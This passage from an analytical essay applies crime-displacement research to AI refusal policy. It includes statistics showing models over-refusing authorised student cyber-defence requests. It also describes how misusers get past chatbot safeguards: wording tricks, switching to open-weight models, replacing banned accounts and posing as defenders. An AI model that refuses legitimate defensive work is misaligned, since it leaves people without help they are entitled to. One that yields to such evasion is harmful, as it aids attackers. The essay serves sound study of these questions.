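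- Offender: they stop, and other people take up the opportunities they leave.

In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) calls the last of these replacement, because the original offenders have stopped. The distinction can be hard to draw. CREST, a British centre for security research, reports in its review *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* that after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or handing over access cards. The employees were new offenders, but recruiting them was also a new method for the traffickers.

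Displaced crime can be more or less serious than the crime it replaces. Guerette calls a shift from robbery to petty theft benign displacement, and a shift to more serious crime malign. Sometimes prevention instead reduces crime beyond the places it protects, which is called a diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars who don't know which alleys have gates may avoid the whole neighbourhood, or decide that checking each alley is too much trouble.

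### Why displacement should be partial

Some theories of crime imply that displacement is inevitable. If upbringing or poverty gives people a fixed drive to offend, blocking one way of offending just leads them to another. Rational-choice theory, which Cornish and Clarke applied to displacement in 1987, holds that offenders weigh the reward of a crime against the effort and risk, often hastily and with poor information. On this view, they will take up a substitute only if it offers a similar reward for an acceptable amount of effort and risk.

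Suppose a thief values a stolen coat at 50 and puts the effort and risk of stealing it at 30, for a gain of 20. A new alarm raises the effort and risk to 60, so the coat is no longer worth stealing. A shop across town sells the same coats and has no alarm. If the effort and risk there, including the trip, come to 45, the thief still gains 5 and will go there. Another thief lives further away, puts the total at 55 and gives up. With many thieves in different positions, some will move and others will stop, so displacement would be total only if the second shop were worth the trip for all of them.

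Casual offenders often won't look for another way to offend when one is blocked. Guerette doubts that hotel guests who pocket small items would seek out hotels that don't secure their alarm clocks. The criminologist Nick Tilley argues more generally that anyone who thinks crime would rise if everyone removed their locks and alarms has to accept that adding them can lower it.

Cornish and Clarke thought that the costs and benefits of each kind of offence set the limits of displacement. Ratcliffe and Breen conclude in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* that different crimes may therefore displace in different ways, or not at all. The criminologist John Eck added that offenders are least likely to move towards unfamiliar places, times, targets and behaviour, which he called familiarity decay.

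### Measuring how much crime moved

Bowers and Johnson, whose work on publicity and burglary came up earlier, proposed a standard measure in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient. It uses crime counts from three areas. A is the treated area, B is the surrounding area where displaced crime would most likely turn up, and C is a control area that shows the general trend. With 0 for the count before the measure and 1 for the count after it, the quotient is

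(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

Suppose crimes in A fall from 100 to 60, crimes in B rise from 80 to 84, and C stays at 1,000. Then

(84/1,000 − 80/1,000) ÷ (60/1,000 − 100/1,000) = 0.004 ÷ (−0.04) = −0.1.

The treated area had 40 fewer crimes and its surroundings had 4 more, so a tenth of the gain was displaced, giving a quotient of −0.1. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole gain, and a lower one would mean that total crime had risen. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, where crime falls in the surroundings too.

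Guerette gives a real example from a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, in the north of England, where a project combined better lighting and fencing with youth work and stricter enforcement. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 around it, while the control area went from 308 to 318. If the neighbourhood had followed the control area's trend, it would have had about 214 crimes, so the project prevented about 104. The same reasoning gives about 27 prevented crimes in the surroundings, and 27 ÷ 104 is 0.26. (Guerette prints 0.411, but the counts don't produce that figure.)

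If the measure fails and crime rises in both A and B, the quotient is positive and can be mistaken for evidence of diffusion. Chance alone typically moves a count of 80 up or down by about 9, so the 4 extra crimes in the first example may be due to chance. Four more crimes would be even harder to notice in a surrounding area with 800, but if the area is too small, displaced crime may occur outside it. Ratcliffe and Breen advise against just drawing a ring around A, because offenders may be reluctant to cross a river, a busy road or the edge of a gang's territory.

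### What the reviews found

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluations checked for several forms of displacement or in several places, so there were 574 observations in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of the observations by type.

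| What might change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the row for place. In the other four rows together, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. The overall result, which criminologists often cite to show that diffusion is as likely as displacement, therefore depends on the row for place.

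These percentages don't measure how much crime moved. Thirteen of the studies had enough data for a net estimate. In those, when crime moved to another place, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the reduction in the treated area, so the measures were still worthwhile when considering only movement between places.

Guerette warns that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions. The evaluations may also have missed some displacement, because offenders can move to another police force's area or switch to crimes that victims seldom report.

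CREST's review of research published up to March 2021 is compatible with Guerette and Bowers's low figures, even though 38 (55%) of the 69 studies that looked for displacement found some. CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted observations, an average of 5.6 per study. If each observation had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about 81% of such studies would find some (1 − 0.74^5.6 ≈ 0.81). CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, though researchers may be more likely to look for diffusion once they have noticed some.

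Meta-analyses pool effect sizes, so they don't count a tiny shift the same as a large one. A 2011 meta-analysis of 16 studies of police work focused on particular places found that diffusion was more likely than displacement. A 2014 meta-analysis of 20 studies of measures covering larger areas found that crime fell on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

A larger review covered 65 studies of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers in the few places with the most crime. Twenty-seven of the studies were randomised trials. The review's summary, Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024), reports that crime fell by a small but meaningful amount and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. These reviews share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

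### The Jersey City study

Most evaluations set out to learn whether a measure worked and consider displacement afterwards. Researchers designed a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, published in 2006, specifically to examine displacement. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes police crackdowns in two small areas, one with a lot of street prostitution and the other with drug dealing and violence. Each area had two surrounding zones where officers were told not to do anything extra. Trained observers made about 6,100 observations of 20 minutes each, before, during and after the crackdowns.

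In the first month, observed prostitution fell by almost 70% and observed drug activity by 55%. Neither moved into the surrounding zones. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution there fell by 38 to 64%, and most of those falls were statistically significant. Drug activity there also fell, but it was already low, and the falls could have been due to chance.

Interviews with people arrested in the two areas help explain the result. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six drug offenders (11.8%) said they had moved. Dealers expected violence if they sold on someone else's territory, and prostitutes preferred streets where they could find help. The offenders also didn't know where the crackdown ended or how long it would last, so it made sense to avoid the neighbouring blocks too.

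More of the offenders had changed their methods, which Weisburd and colleagues describe as "not uncommon". Some prostitutes, for example, arranged dates with clients instead of waiting on the street. Observers on the pavement couldn't see those arrangements, so part of the recorded fall in prostitution may have been a change of method. The researchers thought the public still benefited, because there was less disorder on the street and probably less prostitution in total.

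The study covered two areas of one city and had no comparison areas. The researchers had planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because the crime control measures there were inconsistent. The results therefore apply best to crimes that depend on local customers and contacts, and less well to burglary, since a burglar doesn't need regular customers on the street where he breaks in.

### More recent trials

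Results from newer studies are more mixed. In Bogotá, Colombia, researchers assigned each of 1,919 street segments to receive extra policing, extra city services such as street light repairs, both, or neither for eight months. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) reports that the extra patrols had a negligible direct effect and that an estimated 872 crimes moved to nearby streets.

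Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, in 2012 and 2013. Police closed part of a street for five or six hours and searched about 100 vehicles. Violent crime nearby fell by 35%. It rose by 6% just after the police left, but lower crime over the next two or three days offset the increase. They found no sign of displacement up to 1.5 km away. Carvalho and Guerra suggest that unpredictability helped, since offenders couldn't easily plan around roadblocks that appeared briefly in different places.

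Findings about displacement can also depend on the statistical method. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalysed a policing trial and found significant displacement of violent crime, which the original study had not found, but no displacement of property crime. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) reanalysed a hot spots experiment. Its results made large displacement within a kilometre look unlikely, but they also showed no clear reduction in crime. If a measure doesn't reduce crime, a lack of displacement is little evidence of how offenders react when something stops them.

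Together, the studies indicate that an effective measure is unlikely to shift all the crime it blocks to nearby places. They provide much less evidence about offenders who stay where they are and offend in a different way.

### When offenders change their method

An AI model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime withholds a method, so changes of method are more relevant to refusal rules than changes of place. In Guerette and Bowers's review, displacement to a different method appeared in 22% of the observations that concerned method, the lowest rate for any type of displacement. But there were only 49 such observations, compared with 272 for place, and the evaluations were generally poorly designed to detect a change of method. To detect one, researchers need to know how offenders committed each crime, which an ordinary crime count doesn't show.

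In their 2004 evaluation of alley gates, Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield found that after the gates closed off the backs of houses, burglars more often got in at the front or by other routes, though not immediately. Burglary in the area still fell substantially, and the gates prevented far more burglaries than the switch to other routes added.

Ratcliffe and Breen mention a less favourable case from the Philippines. When customs officials changed their procedures and tightened enforcement, most people who were evading duty found other ways to evade it. CREST also lists a study in which pirates changed tactics after security at sea increased.

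Cheque fraud shows how hard it is to tell whether offenders have adapted. In Sweden, it rose sharply while banks guaranteed cheques. On July 1, 1971, the guarantee ended and anyone paying by cheque had to show identification. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn describe a debate in which many people feared that forgers would replace their income through more serious crimes, perhaps even robbery. According to Guerette, the new rules greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no evidence that offenders switched to a range of other crimes.

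Forgers can also keep forging cheques but change their crime script, the sequence of steps they follow. An identity check blocks one step, and a forger who finds a way around it can leave the others unchanged. Lacoste and Tremblay analysed innovation in cheque forgery this way in a chapter of Smith and Cornish's *Theory for Practice in Situational Crime Prevention* (2003).

New technology gives forgers new ways to commit fraud. Remote deposit lets customers pay in a cheque by sending the bank a picture of it. Banks and other financial institutions reported a 400% increase in cheque fraud through remote deposit between 2012 and 2014, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The increase doesn't prove displacement, because the new service may have attracted new offenders.

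*Counterfeiting credit cards* (Mativat and Tremblay, 1997) describes the same test that Rollins applied to the Kia and Hyundai thefts, checking whether related offences fall as the new one rises. The remote deposit figure does not include this comparison.

The low rate for method is therefore weak evidence that offenders rarely change their methods. Researchers who looked closely often found adaptation, but the alley gates show that a measure can prevent a lot of crime even when some offenders adapt.

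### Terrorists after airport screening

The best-known evidence of substitution concerns terrorism. Hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by the economist William Landes documented the fall over the next three years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical method that tracks several types of attack together and estimates how each changes after a new policy.

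Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed the detectors, but assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-takings rose. The University of Alabama's article on Enders's work, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, describes a one-for-one switch to other attacks that take complex planning. If that is right, the detectors protected air passengers without reducing the total number of such attacks.

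Substitution can also make attacks deadlier. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of protected buildings, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people. In Guerette's terms, that would be malign displacement.

Enders and Sandler also found complements, which are types of attack that tend to rise and fall together. A measure against one type can also reduce another, much like a diffusion of benefits. The drop in diplomatic incidents after airport screening may be an example.

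The one-for-one figure is less certain than it sounds, because the evidence is historical, metal detectors could not be randomly assigned to airports, and terrorist groups, their sponsors and their causes also changed between 1968 and 1988. A systematic review of counter-terrorism measures, summarised by Public Safety Canada, was more cautious. It concluded that metal detectors reduced hijackings and may have displaced attacks to other types, but it found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

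### Which offenders move?

Guerette expects displacement to depend on how motivated offenders are, what they already know how to do, and what other opportunities they have. People who offend to pay for an addiction, and career criminals generally, are more likely to look for a substitute than people who took an easy chance. Someone who steals for money can get it in many ways, while someone who is violent out of anger at a particular situation may have no reason to look for another victim once that situation has changed.

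Much of this is untested theory, as Guerette says, but some of it fits what offenders have told researchers. Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s about what they did when something prevented a burglary, and only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. In London, street closures and intensive policing broke up a street prostitution market, and many of the women left the trade. Researchers learned that these women had sold sex because it was an easy way to make money.

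Moving also takes effort. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) points out that a burglar whose usual neighbourhood gets better locks may need new transport and time to explore another area. Guerette adds that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new places or learn new techniques, so there is less crime in the meantime.

Crimes are probably most open to displacement when many methods lead to the same reward. A customs evader only needs to get the goods through cheaply, and a terrorist group may be able to get publicity from a kidnapping as well as from a hijacking. A terrorist group can also recruit people with the skills a new method requires and keep trying for years. Offences that depend on one unusually easy opportunity, such as taking items from a hotel room, are probably the least open to displacement.

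A refusal rule will tend to work least well against the people it is most important to stop. If an AI model refuses to explain a method, a casual offender may drop the idea, while a fraud gang or a terrorist group is more likely to look for another method. Even then, the refusal can help if the new method takes longer, fails more often or does less damage.

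## Does refusing a question prevent harm or send the user elsewhere?

The finding that crime displacement is usually partial comes from places where offenders had to make an effort to move elsewhere. Someone refused by a chatbot may only have to open another browser tab, so the finding may not apply to refused questions.

### What a refused user can do

Suppose a chatbot declines to tell a would-be shoplifter how thieves deal with security tags. He has at least six options.

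- He can give up.
- He can ask the same chatbot again in other words, which takes seconds.
- He can search the web for a few minutes. What he finds depends on the subject, and people have published a lot about shoplifting.
- He can ask another company's chatbot. This takes about a minute, and companies don't all refuse the same things.
- He can use an open-weight model. Setting one up on his own computer might take an evening and a good graphics card.
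- He can ask on a forum. He may wait days for a reply, and it may come from a swindler, but somebody there may also sell him a tool that does the job.

A burglar who meets a locked alley gate has nothing as cheap as a second search.

The argument for applying the street findings anyway is that some offenders are casual. A bored teenager who asks a chatbot an alarming question may, if refused, lose interest as easily as the burglars who gave up for the day when something got in their way. Some people also offend on impulse, and the impulse can pass during a short delay.

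But burglars who kept looking had to put in much more effort than a user who searches again after a refusal. The thief who decided that a coat across town wasn't worth the trip would have gone if it had taken ten seconds. A second search is unlikely to deter someone who is already prepared to spend an afternoon stealing and risk arrest. Many of the people who give up after a refusal may be people who would never have committed the crime.

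### The marginal-uplift calculation

How much a refusal prevents depends on what misusers could have done without the answer:

harm prevented = number of misusers × (chance of success with the answer − chance with the next best source) × harm of each crime.

Suppose 100 misusers each have a 10% chance of committing the crime successfully if the chatbot answers. (All the figures here are invented.) If refusing lowers that chance to 8%, it prevents 100 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 2 crimes. If refusing lowers it to 2%, it prevents 8.

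The fallback chance is an average over everyone who is refused, including those who give up. It would be 8% if 20 of the 100 gave up and the other 80 found an equally good answer, or if all 100 kept looking and found a slightly worse one. A refusal can therefore work by discouraging people or by leaving them with poorer information, and a count of crimes wouldn't show which.

Refusal imposes a cost on legitimate users. If one asker in fifty is a misuser, there are 4,900 honest users for every 100 misusers. Honest users can look elsewhere too, so each loses only the difference in value between the chatbot's answer and their next best source. Suppose that difference is $1, for a few minutes of extra searching, and each crime does $1,000 of damage. Refusing all of them then costs honest users $4,900. If each misuser has a 10% chance of committing a crime with the chatbot's answer, refusal prevents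 $2,000 of damage when the fallback chance, meaning the chance using other sources, is 8%, and $8,000 when it is 2%. Refusal is worthwhile only if the fallback chance is below 5.1%.

When a good public source such as a police leaflet already answers a question, refusing to answer it prevents less harm and withholds less help, so the refusal may not matter much. But if thieves are better than shopkeepers at finding the leaflet, the rule does more harm than good, because a shopkeeper may take the refusal as final while a determined thief keeps looking.

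Refusal can still be worthwhile when the potential harm is severe. If each crime did $10 million of damage, refusal would be worthwhile even with a fallback chance of 9.9%, because preventing a tenth of a crime on average would be worth $1 million. This is a reasonable argument for refusing questions about mass-casualty weapons even when other sources are nearly as good, but not for refusing questions about shoplifting.

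### What happens when police close a website

Researchers have studied displacement online mostly after police shut something down. The best evidence concerns booters, websites that charge a fee, often a few dollars a month, to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. Customers need almost no skill, and police believe most are minors.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter soon returned under a new web address.

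A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI took down 48 booters, about half of those then working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of them returned, typically within a day. Attacks fell by 20 to 40% worldwide but recovered within about six weeks. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often dip around Christmas. Police seized 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

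The reopened sites got 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, so most customers didn't follow their supplier. The number of attacks recovered anyway, and Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over some of the business or that customers changed to other services and methods.

About three-quarters of the internet addresses that reached a police notice were used to try only one of the seized sites. Those customers may have given up, or they may have gone to a booter that was still open. An internet address also doesn't necessarily correspond to one person.

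Darknet markets, which sell mainly illegal goods through hidden websites, recovered in much the same way. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used Bitcoin transactions to follow 31 large markets, 24 of which closed abruptly because police raided them or the operators ran off with the money. Total trade fell only temporarily, as users quickly moved to other markets.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at people in the UK who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal, and the campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect faded soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

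The adverts are a closer parallel to a chatbot's refusal than the seizures are. They reached people as they were asking and left every other source open, so they are some evidence that a small obstacle can matter, at least with young and casual offenders. But the adverts also warned readers that they could be prosecuted, which many hadn't realised, whereas a chatbot that just says it can't help gives no such warning.

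Comparing refusals with booter closures also calls for caution because a booter's customer needs a working service for every attack, so each closure is a new obstacle. Someone who wants to know a method only has to find it once, and will still know it if an assistant later refuses to explain it.

### What criminals do with AI

The formula also depends on how much a chatbot's answer helps. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in 97,895 cybercrime forum discussions started after November 2022. They read about 3,200 of them closely and later added material up to July 2026.

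Beginners on these forums got little from AI because they couldn't tell when its code was wrong. They did better with ready-made scripts, which other members sell or give away. People who could already program found AI useful, mostly for routine work they had previously done with a search engine. A beginner who wants to attack a website may therefore do better with a ready-made script than with a chatbot, in which case refusing the question wouldn't prevent any harm.

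Refusals by mainstream chatbots caused trouble for forum members, who complained from late 2024 that tricks for getting round the safeguards stopped working within days or weeks. Some turned to open-weight models on their own machines but found them slower and less useful. Others tried products advertised as AI without restrictions, but the makers of one admitted that people could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

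Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back misuse on a large scale, but that they can't deter motivated attackers. They suggest a way to track this friction. Some forum members charge for fake nude images that mainstream models refuse to make, and a rising price would indicate that the refusals were working. (One seller in 2023 asked a dollar a picture.)

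Much of the help that criminals get from AI is with tasks that a model would not refuse. For example, the code for a fraudulent shop's website looks like the code for an honest one. Since January 2026, forum members have widely used Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming in support of illegal businesses.

Forums also offer company, which new members valued as much as the knowledge. Many disliked the idea of learning from a chatbot. A refusal could do harm if it sends a curious teenager to a forum, where people also sell tools and recruit. Nobody seems to know how often this happens.

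The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Closed groups may do better with AI, and people who have found a profitable use for it have reasons to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would normally have led to tools and tutorials for sale, and they found almost none.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues. It covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. In one case, a lone activist used stolen access keys to AI models and sustained a campaign against several victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases and calls them untypical, while Hughes and colleagues studied what ordinary forum members discuss. AI could be transforming a few operations while doing little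 for most beginners.

Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI compared with no AI. That is the wrong comparison for a refusal rule, because an attacker Claude refuses can try another model. Refusing would therefore have prevented less harm than the uplift Anthropic describes, perhaps much less.

### What blocked users did next

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest published case of what followed a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused, and the user stopped writing. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six themes in the original plan, so the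 refusal had barely changed the plan.

The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular picture OpenAI found had 108. The refusal probably doesn't explain this, since the user reported that social media platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. A post's text may also have little effect on its reach. In a separate Russian operation, ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to one request. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 on an account with 827.

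The user in the Takaichi case belonged to an organisation with hundreds of staff and its own copies of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. Few users could go elsewhere so easily after a refusal, so the case is weak evidence of what a lone shoplifter would do.

Other company reports show a similar pattern of persistent groups using several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operations that seemed to use more than one company's models, and a Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban. Google has seen users try to get past refusals by giving a more respectable reason for asking. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, resellers that give Chinese AI companies access to Claude replace each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts. Those customers wanted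 to copy the model rather than commit ordinary crimes, but banned accounts can be replaced in either case.

Yet people don't always choose the easiest substitute. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda. They had to disguise their location to use it, although capable Chinese models were available at home. OpenAI couldn't tell why. The groups may have thought ChatGPT wrote better English, or just been used to it. If habit and quality keep some misusers with one model, its refusals are more likely to prevent harm than the availability of alternatives would suggest.

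In 2025 OpenAI said that such groups were adding AI to old methods to work faster and weren't gaining new means of attack. If so, a refusal mostly slows them down. The newer attacks that Anthropic describes suggest that OpenAI's account was already becoming outdated by the summer of 2026, at least for computer crime.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A refusal by one company matters less if its rivals answer. Even if all the leading companies refused, users could turn to open-weight models. Developers may train these models to refuse too, but those safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out.

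Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is short. On the general index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. For computer attacks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten. The model it tested, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short, narrow tasks and seven months behind on long attacks through simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

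Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for the successor, GLM-5.3, in October. Such figures depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were secret. Developers can prepare for public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

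The best open-weight models need expensive computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the leading ones within a year. That delay may be part of why forum members were disappointed with the models they could run themselves.

The gap between the leading companies' models and open-weight models doesn't matter for shoplifting, because models from several years ago could list the common methods, and so can a leaflet. It matters for difficult technical work that only the newest models can do. If every leading company refused to help with a new kind of attack, attackers would have to wait roughly half a year for an open-weight model that could help them.

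Suppose misusers who are refused have a 2% chance of committing the crime another way before that model arrives, and an 8% chance afterwards. With the earlier figures, refusing prevents 8 crimes per 100 misusers at first and only 2 later. Half a year is still valuable if defenders use it. It is longer than the 43 days organisations typically take to patch a flaw under attack, but it may not be long enough for a hospital with old equipment.

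Attackers can already use AI for some of the difficult work. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A closed model's refusal to do the same would stop only attackers who didn't know about GLM-5.3 or couldn't afford it.

Defenders use the same substitutes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A security team that gets a refusal can do the same, so it loses less help. A shopkeeper or a small charity is less likely to have heard of GLM-5.2, so a refusal may leave them with less help than a security team would have.

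### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to follow individual users after a refusal. AI companies can see whether someone asks again on their own service, but they can't tell a user who goes to a rival or a search engine from one who gives up. OpenAI learned what happened in the Takaichi case only because the user came back for help with the report. Researchers who study forums can find posts by users who went elsewhere, but users who gave up have no reason to post about it.

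The fallback chance is therefore unknown for nearly every kind of question. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to measuring the difference in the formula, but it could easily have missed a real effect. Its comparison group also had no AI, whereas a refused user can often turn to another model.

Researchers could learn more without much risk. To test how good other sources are, they could collect questions that a leading model refuses but that experts consider fairly harmless, and give volunteers half an hour to answer them using anything except that model. To learn how many people look elsewhere after a refusal, a company could answer or refuse some borderline questions at random, then ask the users a day later whether they had found an answer and where. Honest users might well reply, but thieves probably wouldn't, and estimating how much harm refusals prevent requires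 knowing how many thieves look elsewhere.

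## Can a model know who is a defender?

A company that wants its model to help only defenders has to distinguish them from other users. The easiest evidence to get is the user's own word, but anyone can type "I run a shop" or "I work in computer security". The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 posed as defenders.

### What a claim is worth

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is malicious. Malicious people expect that giving a good reason will help, so 90% claim a defensive purpose. Most honest people don't think to explain themselves, so only 30% claim one. (These figures are invented.) A million askers would then divide as follows.

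| | Claim a defensive purpose | Make no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 299,700 | 699,300 |

Of the 300,600 people who make the claim, 900 are malicious, or about 3 in 1,000. Making the claim about triples the probability that someone is malicious, because malicious people are three times as likely to make it (90% ÷ 30% = 3). But a model that refused everyone who made it would still turn away 333 honest people for every malicious one.

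Under the rule that answering should do more good than harm, the model should answer people who claim to be defenders as long as the extra harm each misuser does is less than 333 times the benefit to each honest user. For people who make no claim, the limit is 6,993 times. The claim therefore matters only for questions between those limits, where the model would refuse people who say they are defenders and answer people who give no reason. That policy would be absurd, and malicious users would soon learn not to give a reason.

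A defensive reason can be reassuring if honest people give one more often than malicious people do. If 60% of honest people and 30% of malicious ones gave such a reason, giving one would halve the odds that a person was malicious. OpenAI's shoplifting pair depends on a similar difference, since shopkeepers have more reason than thieves to mention a shop. I know of no published estimate of these percentages for any real question.

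The percentages would also change once people knew the rule. *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rule has to work even if users largely know it, so a model can trust a user who claims to be a nurse only on signals that are hard to fake. A long chat history that fits a nurse's work might be enough, but a claim in the first message isn't. Even a long history may become easier to fake, because another AI model could help write it.

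### Students who were telling the truth

A model can treat a true claim as suspicious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

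The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The models refused more often when a request contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload". They also refused more often when the student mentioned being authorised, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

| Type of request | Refused |
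|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a claim | 50.0% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, and none about analysing logs.

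Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor that used a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning distinguished refused requests from answered ones about 83% of the time. One that used only the attack words and claims of authorisation was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is a problem for defenders because they have to talk about attacks.

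Most of these comparisons are observational. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something risky, in which case the risk could explain the extra refusals. To check this, the researchers had a language model reword the requests to remove the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the study's best evidence that the claims themselves increased refusals. However, the one rewording they print also changes other phrases and still mentions a cybersecurity challenge. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so some refusals might have turned into answers if the researchers had sent the same requests again, which they don't report doing.

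Going by the published percentages, only about 140 requests contained a claim of authorisation, and about ten of those also contained attack vocabulary, so the 50.0% figure represents roughly five refusals. The claims were also labelled by keywords, including "our network" and "competition", which students could use without claiming permission.

The researchers also used keywords to count refusals. Their software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of several phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful guide to hardening a system could easily include that phrase, which may partly explain why such a harmless task had the highest refusal rate.

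Three of the researchers read 200 of the answers to check the software. It had marked 50% as refusals, while the readers marked 35%. Its labels matched theirs on 80% of the answers, which implies that it wrongly marked 35 answers as refusals and missed 5 refusals. If it made errors at the same rates throughout, the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%, because the few refusals it missed among the many answers it passed would offset those it marked wrongly. But the refusal rate would be about 18% with a claim of authorisation and 12% without one, a smaller gap than the one reported.

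All three models date from 2024. The study shows that suspicion of claims hurt honest students, but because the data contain no attackers, it can't show whether the same suspicion would have stopped anyone malicious.

### Have newer models improved?

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests of somewhat older models and from companies' own reports.

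In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests to find security flaws in websites. Three models refused every request to test harmless practice pages that appeared to belong to real organisations. In more realistic tests involving sites from sectors such as healthcare and the power grid, where the researchers thought models should refuse, six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time. Models found out what the target was and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts.

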